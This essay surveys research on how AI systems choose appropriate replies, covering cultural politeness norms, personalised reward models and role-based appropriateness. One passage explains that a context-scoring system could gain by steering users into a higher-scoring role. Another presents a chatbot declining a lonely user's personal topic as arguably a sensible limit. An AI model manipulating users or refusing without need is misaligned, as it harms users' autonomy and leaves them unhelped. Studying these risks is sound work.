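*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people make offers they may not mean, decline things they may want, and insist. In one example, a taxi driver in Iran says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreigner might thank him warmly and get out, but an Iranian passenger would insist on paying.

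Concern for face explains the ritual. The driver can be generous, and the passenger can show that they won't take advantage of him. If the passenger accepts, the driver loses his fare and can hardly ask for it without taking back his offer. The preferred response in the taxi is to refuse, whereas it was to accept when Rose invited Bea for coffee.

When an offer is sincere, people show it partly by repeating it after a refusal. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first and can accept later. But refusing first isn't always safe either. If an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, turning it down could seem disrespectful.

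Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 such scenes to 33 people and compared their replies with the expected ones. In this study, heritage speakers are people with a family connection to Persian who know the norms less well than native speakers.

| Group (11 people each) | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
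| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The non-Iranians did nearly as well as the others where directness was fine, but badly in scenes that called for taarof. General politeness didn't make up for this. In a related test, software rated 84% of one AI model's replies at least somewhat polite, but only 42% met Persian expectations. The groups were small, and the expected replies came from academic and cultural references. Even native speakers missed almost one in five of the scenes that called for taarof, so the rule scholars describe is probably a bit neater than the one people follow.

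According to Goddard and Wierzbicka, it is impolite in Japan to ask people outside one's family and close friends what they want to eat. A good host works out what the guest would like and serves it. An American host who keeps offering choices to be attentive would therefore seem rude there, even though giving people options seems like an obvious way to respect their freedom.

### Compliments in Xi'an

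The rules discussed so far have looked fairly stable. Compliments are a harder case, because researchers who returned to the same city found that the replies had changed.

In a study published in 1993, the linguist Rong Chen gave Americans and people in the Chinese city of Xi'an written situations and asked how they would respond to compliments. The Americans accepted the compliment 39.3% of the time. The Chinese respondents accepted it 1.0% of the time and rejected it 95.7% of the time. Chen attributed this to modesty, which is a large part of a good self-image in China, whereas belittling yourself often damages your image in the United States. The scholar Ma gave the example of a host whose guest praises the food. If the host agrees, she implies that she spent a long time cooking it, and the guest feels guilty about eating it.

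Chen and Yang (2010), in *Responding to compliments in Chinese*, repeated the survey with a younger generation of students in the same city. This time 62.6% of the replies accepted the compliment and only 9.1% rejected it. *Different generations, different face* (He, 2012) dates the two surveys to 1991 and 2008.

The headline figures exaggerate the change somewhat. As Jia (2026), in *Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses*, points out, the first study counted explanations as rejections, while the second counted them as deflections, meaning replies that neither accept nor reject the compliment. Explanations made up 18.8% of the earlier replies, so the fairer comparison is between the last two rows here:

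| Xi'an respondents | Accept | Deflect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, as first counted | 1.0% | 3.4% | 95.7% |
| 1991, explanations moved to "deflect" | 1.0% | 22.2% | 76.9% |
| 2008 | 62.6% | 28.3% | 9.1% |

That is still an enormous shift for 17 years. Chen and Yang attribute it to Western influence in Xi'an since the early 1990s. This is plausible, but the 2008 students accepted compliments much more often than the Americans Chen had studied, so they can't just have been copying American manners unless Americans had changed a lot too.

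Both surveys also asked people what they would say, which may differ from what they do say. Studies of real conversations, which Jia collects, suggest that the old modesty rule hasn't disappeared. In Beijing, people accepted 43.5% of compliments when only two people were talking, but 17.6% when a third person was there, presumably because bragging is worse in front of an audience. In conversations that the linguist Yun He studied, younger speakers accepted 66% of compliments and older speakers 49%. The older speakers would probably have accepted fewer if they had kept the rule that Chen described.

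### What a changing rule is worth

I think the rule was more than a habit, even though students later dropped it. Vocabulary can change just as quickly, and people still have to use words that their listeners know. Someone who cheerfully accepted every compliment in Xi'an in 1991 may well have seemed conceited, even though their children's generation would do the same.

Neither survey can fully settle this, because counting replies doesn't show whether people think less of someone for a reply. Jia's own experiment comes closer. In April 2019, 512 students of English at Chinese universities each read one scene in which a student accepts, deflects or rejects a compliment. They rated accepting as the most appropriate reply, at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for deflecting and 2.81 for rejecting. They also found accepting slightly more conceited than rejecting, at 2.35 against 2.10, but both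 scores are low. So a trace of the old rule remained, and the students barely penalized breaking it. Jia chose English majors because Western values had influenced them heavily, so other Chinese people might have judged acceptance more harshly.

The result also depended on who gave the compliment. In one scene, an American who speaks some Chinese praises Xiaohong's English. The students found accepting the compliment no more appropriate than the other replies, and clearly more conceited. Jia suggests that they may have been drawing on both Chinese and American norms. One student approved of Xiaohong accepting because it matched the "American mentality". An instruction to follow the community's rules gives little guidance when the speakers come from different communities.

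The name of a country therefore doesn't give an AI system enough information to choose a reply. The right reply to a compliment in China depends on the decade, the generation and whether anyone else is listening. By 2008, a system trained on the 1991 answers would have recommended a kind of reply that fewer than one student in ten would give. Newer evidence could fix that, but a model trained on decades of text may have trouble distinguishing the current rule from older ones.

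Even an up-to-date rule would not resolve much of the disagreement. In Jia's experiment, neither age nor gender explained how students judged the replies. Their views of Xiaohong's motives explained their ratings better. Students who took a deflection as modesty rated it 3.04 for appropriateness, while those who saw another reason for it rated it 2.75. One student thought a modest-sounding answer about a speech was "a bit pretentious", while another found a similar answer about her English perfectly acceptable.

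## The case for following the individual

Marta and Inês are both 34 and Portuguese, and they do payroll in the same Lisbon office. One evening, each tells an AI system, "My presentation went badly." Marta wants sympathy first, while Inês finds sympathy from a machine irritating and wants it to ask which part went wrong. Even complete information about Portuguese manners, people in their thirties and payroll offices wouldn't let the system tell them apart, so it would probably give one of them a response she doesn't want.

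People who think a machine should follow the individual expect such pairs to be common. They also think people have a claim to be addressed as they wish, whatever is usual among their neighbours.

### What a group label leaves out

In the earlier example of two countries that disagree about replies A and B, a system that always identified the country correctly would satisfy 80% of people. The other 20% disagree with the majority in their own country, so the system would have to know what each person wants, and knowing more about the country wouldn't help.

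Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that choosing replies at random in proportion to the votes doesn't solve this. In a population split 51 to 49, it leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. A system with information about what each person wants can do better, and in theory it can never do worse, because it could always give everyone the popular reply.

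Studies of annotators, the people who label text for AI research, suggest that group labels are often a poor substitute for knowledge of the individual. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that models predicted a person's ratings better when they could learn from that person's earlier ratings, and that adding demographic details brought no further improvement.

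*Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about a person from an average for their group. Even if Portuguese users as a whole liked warm replies, Inês might not. But the same review finds that group attributes matter more for socially charged judgements, such as whether a remark is toxic, than for judging whether two words mean the same. Judgements about manners are probably closer to the first kind. And when someone writes to a system for the first time, it may know nothing about them except their group.

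### The claim to be addressed as you wish

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled choices serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that the mismatches add up for people who are in the minority on several points. Suppose 60% of people like a model's default level of formality, 60% like its default level of detail and 60% like its default tone, and that these preferences are unrelated. Then the default would suit only about 22% of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) in all three respects.

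Gârbacea also appeals to autonomy, the idea that people should be able to set their own preferences without having the dominant group's norms imposed on them. This argument doesn't depend on how many people share a preference. If a user asks an assistant to stop apologising, the request counts even if nobody else has ever made it.

She limits the claim to matters that mainly affect the user, such as tone, length and format. Standards for accuracy and the safety of other people should stay the same for everyone. Within those limits, she says, personalisation helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. That is too optimistic, because a system that misreads someone with ordinary tastes will give them a worse reply than the default would have.

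### Instructions and stored profiles

The simplest way to follow an individual is to let them say what they want. Inês can write "Be brief and don't comfort me" in a settings page, and the system adds this text to the start of every conversation. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls this an explicit preference, as opposed to one the system infers from behaviour. It also distinguishes preferences about how to communicate, which often hold across tasks, from preferences about what matters in a given context.

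A stored profile collects facts about a user and their past preferences over time. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of more than 1.3 million personalised examples to train models to use these profiles. Their methods raised accuracy by an average of 17.06% across four benchmarks.

A longer user profile doesn't always help a model. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model predicted what users would want in one area of life from preferences they had expressed in others. Accuracy rose from 46.25% to 82.5% when the stored preferences reflected the same personality trait as the question. Adding two unrelated preferences to the five useful ones lowered accuracy.

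In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested ways of describing users to a model, using 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. The 152 user profiles came from a nationally representative survey and recorded how much each person cared about values such as security or independence. Giving the model only the values relevant to each question worked better than giving it the whole profile or the user's demographics.

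### Shared features and personal weights

Some people never write instructions, and others can't say what they like until they see it. A reward model fitted to one person could learn from their choices instead. Training a separate model from scratch for each user typically takes thousands of choices, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and hardly anyone will supply that many.

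Several groups of researchers arrived at the same solution at about the same time. They assume that everyone judges replies by the same few features but cares about them to different degrees:

score for user u = (u's weight on feature 1 × reply's value on feature 1) + (u's weight on feature 2 × reply's value on feature 2) + …

The features are the same for all users, so a reward model like the one in *FaST* (2025) has to learn only the weights for each user.

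In this example, the features are warmth and brevity, and there are two possible replies to the message about the presentation. The long reply, "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable afternoon. Do you want to talk it through, or leave it for tonight?", gets 3 for warmth and 1 for brevity. The short reply, "Which part went wrong?", gets 1 for warmth and 3 for brevity.

| User | Weight on warmth | Weight on brevity | Score of long reply | Score of short reply |
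|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Inês | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The long reply scores 1.2 points higher than the short one for Marta, so under the Bradley–Terry formula there is a 77% chance that she picks it. The short reply scores 0.8 points higher for Inês, so there is a 69% chance that she picks that one. A system that used their average weights would send both of them the long reply.

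In practice, a training program finds the features, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It takes many people's choices, each labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made it, and finds features and weights that together make those choices probable. It then freezes the features, so fitting a new user means finding only a few weights, a statistical problem with well-understood solutions. Barreto and colleagues point out that people only have to choose and don't need to be able to name what they care about. But the features the program finds may not correspond to anything as recognisable as warmth.

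Some methods allow only weights of zero or more, which limits whose preferences they can represent. They can describe someone who doesn't care about warmth but not someone who dislikes it, unless coldness is a separate feature. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial users with opposite tastes. With a single feature, a method that allowed negative weights correctly predicted 89% of choices, while one that didn't predicted 51%, about the rate expected by chance.

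Barreto and colleagues also tested their model on artificial users, who liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Two chatbots from 2024 that received the same ten choices in their prompts did no better than chance. But real people seldom judge a reply by how many adverbs it has, so the result mostly shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

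Shenfeld and colleagues tested their version on real people. Their program chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible, and needs 10 to 20 answers. People preferred the resulting replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. The study compared these replies with the default, not with replies fitted to other users, so some of the advantage could have come from changes that most users would like.

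### Learning where to start

To fit a new user's weights, a system starts from initial values and adjusts them after each choice. The initial values matter a lot when the user has made few choices. In a typical training step, each weight changes by the step size multiplied by how unexpected the choice was and by the difference between the two replies on that weight's feature.

Suppose the system starts a new user with weights of 0.5 for warmth and 0.5 for brevity, and a step size of 0.2. The two replies tie, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Inês picks the short one. Her weight on brevity rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, and her weight on warmth falls by the same amount. Her weights are now 0.3 for warmth and 0.7 for brevity, so the system will send her the short reply next time. If she had started at 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for brevity, the same choice would have moved her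 weights to about 0.57 and 0.43, and she would still get the long reply.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a way of finding a good starting point automatically. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, applied it to personal reward models and called their method Meta Reward Modeling. It treats each user as a small learning task:

1. Give every user in the training data the same starting weights.
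2. Adjust each user's weights with one training step, using about a tenth of their choices.
3. Check how well the adjusted weights predict the rest of that user's choices.
4. Change the shared starting weights, and the features themselves, so that the adjusted weights would have predicted better. Users whom the model still predicts badly count for more.

After many rounds, a single step from the starting weights tends to help. The model for a new user starts from these weights and needs only a step or so.

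Cai and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real choices. PRISM contains conversations between chatbots and people from many countries, and the researchers used 1,287 participants with about six conversations each. In the other set, 40 people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. "Newer base" means the method started from a later general-purpose reward model.

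| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 training choices per person | Reddit, 150 training choices per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everyone | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Personal weights, no learned start (LoRe) | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

The learned start matters. Without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the shared model. But the improvement over treating everybody alike is small, at most 0.9 points on PRISM, and about half of that seems to come from the newer base. For the tenth of users whom the method predicted worst, it was right only about 38% of the time. With so few test choices per person, some users would fall below 50% by chance alone, but a system that followed these predictions would still have served them badly.

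### Why the gains are so small

Eldagla and colleagues found even less benefit from modeling individuals. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then deleted the personal part. On Community Alignment, a set of choices from people in five countries, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part brought no reliable benefit on PRISM either. Yet when the researchers planted strong, opposed preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find large differences.

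They also found a mistake in the code released with LoRe, an earlier method of the same type. The code wrapped each rejected reply in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify it by its punctuation alone. Correcting this cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) suggests that people like Marta and Inês may still want different things despite these results. It analysed the PRISM ratings of 1,396 people and found that they differed consistently in how much they favoured certain features, especially length. But about six conversations per person gave only poor estimates of those tastes. Personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 points, while a better shared model improved them by 1.11. A developer with limited money would probably do more good by improving the shared model first, though this would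 not help Inês if she is in the minority.

### Changing the model or only the reply

A personal reward model only scores replies, so a developer still has to get the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for doing this into those that train the chatbot and those that act only while it is replying.

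| Method | Does it change the model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Put instructions or a profile in the prompt | No | Space is limited, and profiles go out of date |
| Use a personal reward model to guide or choose the reply | No | Every reply takes extra computing |
| Train a small add-on for each user | Yes, for that user | Training is complicated |
| Train one model to follow any profile | Yes, once for everybody | The user has to supply a profile |

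Shenfeld and colleagues guided the reply without changing the chatbot. Barreto and colleagues had existing models write up to 40 replies to each message and used the personal scores to pick one. Cai and colleagues only predicted choices, so their results don't show whether anyone would be happier with the replies.

If Inês changes her mind, methods that act only at reply time let the developer replace a line of text or a few weights without retraining anything. But she may not know what to correct if her profile consists of two numbers attached to unnamed features.

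### Choices that people would take back

Even a perfect prediction of what Inês will choose may not show what she would want on reflection. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers when hints would teach them more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the more general objection that satisfying a preference now can lead to regret later, while something that feels burdensome now may be welcome in hindsight. It proposes judging a whole course of interactions by whether the person still supports it at the end, which it calls reflective endorsement.

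That test also has a weakness, because the system may have helped form the views the person ends up with. After a year of ready-made answers, the learner might be content never to have learned the subject. Gârbacea likewise warns that a system could shift people's preferences while appearing to serve them.

A single choice is also ambiguous. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a hypothetical student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet, but a standard reward model starts out treating every such difference as an equally plausible reason. Similarly, Inês may have picked the short reply only because she was in a hurry, like the earlier user on the train.

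The natural reply is that people can say what they want and correct a system that gets it wrong. Gârbacea thinks users should be able to view, change and delete what a system has inferred about them, and that what they state should override what it infers. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a program that, after each choice a person makes, describes in plain words what it would infer about them. The person can then accept, change or remove the inference. They tested it with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The corrections made predictions more accurate, and participants preferred the resulting profiles. The experiments didn't test how people want a machine to speak to them, but the method could probably be used for that too.

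Statements about preferences have to be fairly concrete to be of much use. Chen and colleagues found that people who said an attribute such as factuality mattered to them did tend to favour models that other people saw as strong on it. Their stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, which the survey hadn't asked about. But people who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so specific requests seem to be better evidence than a list of general values. Similarly, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that the criteria experts give may not fully capture how they score.

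Still, a mismatch between what people say and what they choose doesn't show that we should discard what they say. If the learner writes "make me work for it" and then keeps asking for the answer, the instruction fails to predict the requests, but it may be much closer than the requests are to what the learner would endorse on reflection. Anyone who objects that choices are unreflective can't also dismiss statements merely because they predict choices badly.

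A more practical limit on corrections is that people must notice there is something to correct. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over repeated sessions, people whose model remembered earlier conversations may have disclosed more about themselves, but they did not rate the conversations as more intimate than other participants did. An instruction also rarely covers everything its author would want it to. Inês wrote "Be brief and don't comfort me" with work in mind, and she may not want the system to apply it the night before her biopsy.

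## The case for following the situation and the role

The day before her biopsy, Inês mentions it to three people. Her doctor asks whether she takes anything that thins the blood. A close friend offers to come along and wait. When she phones her bank to move an appointment, the clerk hopes the biopsy goes well and offers her a new time on Thursday. All three replies are good, but they aren't interchangeable. A friend who only asked about her medication would seem cold, and a bank clerk who asked about it would be prying.

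Inês has the same nationality and tastes in all three conversations, so neither can explain why the right replies differ. They differ because of her relationship with each person and the job that person is doing. On this view, a machine should work out the situation and its role in it before it considers anyone's tastes.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, refuses to discuss the user's personal life, and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This would look like a programming error in a wellness app's mental health screener, but it might look like a sensible limit in a maths tutor or a sales agent. The example is a bit too neat, because most parents would want a human maths tutor to do more than change the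 subject, though they wouldn't want the tutor to start a therapy session.

### "I can't make it today"

Suppose someone asks an AI system to help them cancel lunch with a close friend. It is nine in the morning, lunch is at one, and the message will be a private text. "Can't make it today, sorry! Tomorrow?" is probably enough. Each row of the table changes only one detail of this case.

| What changes | A message that might fit | Reason |
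|---|---|---|
| Relationship: the lunch is with a manager | "I'm sorry, I can't make lunch today because a client has moved a call. Would tomorrow suit you?" | A manager may take a bare cancellation as a slight |
| Audience: the lunch is with a group, and the message goes to the group chat | "Can't make it today, sorry! Have fun" | The others can go ahead, and a private reason would reach all of them |
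| Channel: email | The same content, with a greeting and a name at the end | Emails have their own conventions |
| Urgency: the friend is already at the table | "Not coming, so sorry, don't wait! Will explain later" | The friend needs the news before the excuse |

The last row reverses the usual way of giving a dispreferred response, because delay is rude when someone is sitting alone in a restaurant.

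The message has to change from draft to draft even though the sender's country and tastes stay the same. The drafts are only illustrations, and many people would word them differently. The factors also combine, so three relationships, two audiences, three channels and two levels of urgency already give 36 cases. People don't learn manners by memorizing a rule for each case.

### How people know what fits

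Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, try to explain how people manage this, and what follows for machines. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People mostly act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does someone like me do in a situation like this? The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen.
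2. The answers depend on the situation, on people's roles and identities, and on their culture. Someone may joke about their own father, for instance, but a listener who agrees too warmly gives offence.
3. A system with a single standard for every setting has to avoid whatever would offend in any of them, so it ends up sounding like a corporate helpline.
4. A chatbot also knows much less about the setting than its user does. It may not know who is writing, why, or whether a crowd is reading along.
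5. Developers should therefore give systems more information about the setting, and let communities and app makers set different standards for different uses.

Suppose a phone has two apps that run on the same model, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. Either could do the other's job, but a user who opens the comedy app has accepted that it may joke and swear. The user's choice of app sets the system's role, so the system doesn't have to collect the user's age, gender or race.

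Leibo and colleagues separate norms between strangers, which no individual can change alone, from the habits that friends and relatives work out between themselves. They compare most AI tools to a merchant serving a customer, and companion chatbots to friends. They think personalisation solves only part of the problem. A user might set up an assistant to use slurs in private, but that doesn't permit it to use them when writing to somebody else. In the milder case of the cancelled lunch, the recipient likewise didn't choose the sender's settings.

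*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the theory, challenges the idea that people start out with preferences and then act to satisfy them. It holds that people acquire their tastes from the society around them, largely by absorbing and continuing patterns of behaviour. If so, a system that follows Inês's tastes is already following, in part, the groups she learned them from. This doesn't imply that her tastes count for less. Rival theories can explain many of the same facts, so the main argument for this one is that it is simpler, but the case for paying attention to roles doesn't depend on the whole theory.

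### Why preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by a more philosophical route:

1. People form preferences out of their values, their reasons and the norms around them. A preference is therefore evidence about what matters to someone, but it isn't the foundation.
2. Preferences differ between contexts, change over time and depend on other people, so a system that tries to match them has to choose which ones to match.
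3. The preferences can't settle that choice by themselves. It takes some further standard.
4. For a system that does a particular job, the natural standard is what doing the job well involves.
5. People disagree about such standards, so everyone with a stake in the system should have a part in negotiating them.

*Constructive Alignment* supports the second and third steps by arguing that people form some preferences during the interaction itself.

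According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already train systems on role standards without describing it that way. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than choosing the one they would enjoy. Leibo and colleagues likewise compare raters to jurors who apply a rule they are given. A reward model trained on such choices learns an approximation of the rule, including the raters' misunderstandings of it.

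Someone who favours following the individual can reasonably object that Inês's preferences can include preferences about roles. She wants blunt questions from her doctor and company from her friend, so a detailed enough model of her would get both right, and the role would be just one of its inputs.

Giving people the response they want works for many everyday replies, but it can conflict with the duties of a role. A patient may want to hear that a lump is harmless, but a doctor who knows otherwise shouldn't say so. The doctor has this duty whether or not the patient is later grateful.

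The other weakness is that a system that scores its replies differently in each context, and tries to maximize the total, can have an incentive to change the context. Suppose its replies typically score 8 points when it acts as a companion and 5 when it acts as an examiner. Ten exchanges, half in each role, total 65 points. If it can nudge the user into treating it as a companion all ten times, it gets 80. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that compare outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences. Such a system would try to be a good examiner while in that role, and would gain nothing by steering the user toward a different one. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

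For general-purpose assistants, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, and it is slow to carry a preference from one context into another. It leaves hard choices to the person and refuses to harm others on their behalf. It would hesitate before applying Inês's "don't comfort me" to her biopsy.

### Asking for the missing fact

A system can't follow a situation it has no information about. Researchers have built greeting robots that take the social setting as an input, but a chatbot often has only a few lines of text. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) describes a system that helps people answer messages and sometimes asks them a question first.

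One part of PragAlign reads the request and marks each relevant fact, such as the relationship or the deadline, as observed, inferred or unknown. The other part decides whether to go ahead or ask one question, and it should ask only if the answer could change the reply. A general-purpose model then writes the message. PragAlign is designed not to infer the right reply from a cultural label, so learning that a professor is Japanese shouldn't by itself make the message more indirect. To teach the system when to ask, the researchers wrote artificial scenarios in pairs, one with all the important facts and one with a decisive fact missing.

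Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers, each working in their own language, then ranked three replies in each of ten scenarios from 1 (most appropriate) to 3. "Direct" replies came from the writing model alone, and "Rule" replies from the same model with a general reminder to consider relationship, channel and tone.

| Replies | Chinese: average rank | Chinese: ranked first | Japanese: average rank | Japanese: ranked first |
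|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 15.6% | 1.87 | 30% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 33.3% | 2.17 | 30% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 51.1% | 1.97 | 40% |

The Chinese speakers clearly favoured PragAlign, by similar margins in simple and complex scenarios. When they ranked it last, they tended to complain about length and detail. There was no significant difference among the Japanese speakers' rankings, and none of the three gave PragAlign a better average rank than both alternatives. The two groups had the same favourite in five of the ten scenarios, and in four of those it was PragAlign.

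Three Japanese speakers are too few to support much of a conclusion about Japan. The Chinese result is stronger, but when PragAlign asked a question, its reply could use a fact that the other replies lacked. The comparison therefore shows that the extra fact, the analysis, or both helped. The judges saw only the finished replies, so their rankings don't account for the inconvenience of answering questions.

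Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include that nuisance in their rule. A system should ask if

expected score after the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected score of acting now

Suppose a user says only "Tell Sam I can't make it today", and Sam is equally likely to be the user's manager or a friend. A formal draft scores 1 if Sam is the manager and 0.5 if Sam is a friend, while a casual draft scores 0.2 and 1. Without asking, the system should write the formal draft, which has the higher expected score, 0.75. If it asks, it can always write the draft that scores 1, a gain of 0.25. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, it should ask. But if earlier messages make it 90% likely that Sam is the manager, the formal draft's expected score is already 0.95, and asking would gain only 0.05, which is less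 than the penalty.

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still not be worth asking. For example, the system may have no information about which restaurant Sam booked, but the name wouldn't change the message.

Drafting without asking can score better than asking first if the user can correct the draft before it goes out. Assume the odds are even again and a correction lowers the score by 0.1. The formal draft then scores 1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, when the user has to correct it. That averages 0.95, compared with 0.9 for asking first, if we ignore the time spent reading a wrong draft. An assistant that sends messages by itself can't rely on the user to correct them first.

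Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the rule on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, their system satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. Language models played the users, so the study did not test real people's patience.

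The rule may also overlook a harm. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whom a model had asked clarifying questions spent less time checking its reply and were more willing to use it unchanged. Errors were more likely to remain on points the model had asked about than on other points. People seem to assume that the system used their answers. So if an assistant asks whether Sam is the manager and then writes "Can't make it, sorry!" anyway, the user may well send it.

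### Roles differ between communities

The role doesn't always determine the norm. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, cite a comparison of emails in which British and Australian undergraduates made requests of university staff. The British students showed deference, while the Australians wrote to their lecturers as social equals and stressed what they had in common. The roles and the language are the same in both countries, so a system couldn't tell which norm applied just from knowing that a student was writing to a lecturer.

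Leibo and colleagues can accept this, because culture is already part of their theory and influences which roles exist. They retell a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, who gets stranded overnight in Dallas and happily phones an old college friend. If she were stranded in Tokyo, where another college friend lives, she would hesitate to call him because she wouldn't know what friendship requires there. He might find the call rude or feel obliged to entertain her.

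The role view therefore conflicts less with following the community's rules than it first appears to. A machine needs to know both the community's rules and the role, since British students, too, write differently to their friends than to their lecturers.

### What role does a chatbot have?

People have had centuries to work out what to expect from doctors and clerks, but much less time with chatbots. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed 30 conversations in which British and American users cooked with help from an assistant they believed was automated. Sixteen users were brisk, often typing just "next". Seven were polite and appreciative, six asked many questions and occasionally said thanks, and one treated the assistant much like a person and apologised to it. Although they all had the same kind of task, they seem to have had different ideas of what they were talking to.

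Borrowing a human role doesn't fully solve the problem. Earp and colleagues point out that AI systems don't get tired and probably have no conscious experience, which affects how well they can fill a role built around care. A friend's offer to wait at the hospital means something partly because the friend would give up a morning to do it. A chatbot using the same warm words would copy a friend's manner but couldn't make the offer.

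The two-app example avoids the problem by letting users choose the role, which works well where separate apps exist. But many people use one chat window for tax questions, bad news and jokes, sometimes within an hour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reply that "assistant" is a role too. The ideal of a good assistant helps rule out taking preferences too far or helping to harm someone, but it gives little guidance on manners. A good human assistant might offer sympathy first or get straight to the problem, and the ideal doesn't determine which a system should do for Marta.

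### Who decides what the role requires

Someone also has to write down the norms or choose the examples from which the system learns them. Earp and colleagues stress that a third party, the provider, shapes every exchange between a user and an AI system. Some providers publish their rules, but a published rule can still serve the company better than the user.

Leibo and colleagues would have a provider supply a base model with basic safety and legal safeguards, and let app makers and communities adapt copies to their own norms. They admit that an extremist network could adapt its copy to deny the Holocaust, and they have no general rule for when the provider should step in. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) suggests fixed minimum rules against serious harm, deception and coercion, with local norms applied on top of them and personal adjustments allowed within both.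 Someone would still have to interpret the minimum rules, for example by deciding whether a polite "fine" counts as deception.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several replies to the worry that people will never agree. One is that people can agree on a limited set of standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Another is that different groups can use different systems where a system's behaviour hardly affects anyone outside the group. The second reply suits manners well, because little harm is done if one office expects a reason with every cancelled lunch and the office next door doesn't.

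They also suggest that where people haven't agreed on norms, a system could follow the norms they would agree to. This is riskier, because somebody has to guess what those are. An employer setting up an assistant that staff use to call in sick may guess that everyone would accept giving a reason, but the staff might prefer to say "I can't make it today" without giving one.

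## How much differs between countries, situations and people

The four views disagree partly about the facts of how preferences vary. If people's ideas of a good reply differ mostly from country to country, a system should learn each country's rules. If people within a country disagree about as much as people from different countries, it should learn about the individual. If the same person wants different things at work and at a funeral, it should consider the situation first. Two large studies each measured only part of this variation.

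### Dividing up the variation

Statisticians compare how much countries, situations and people contribute to differences in ratings by dividing up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their overall mean. Suppose two people in each of two countries rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is to answer an offer with a bare "No". Each person rates it once for a shop assistant offering a bag and once for a friend offering dinner.

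| Person | Country | Shop assistant | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | First | 9 | 5 |
| Bruno | First | 6 | 2 |
| Chloe | Second | 8 | 4 |
| Dev | Second | 5 | 1 |

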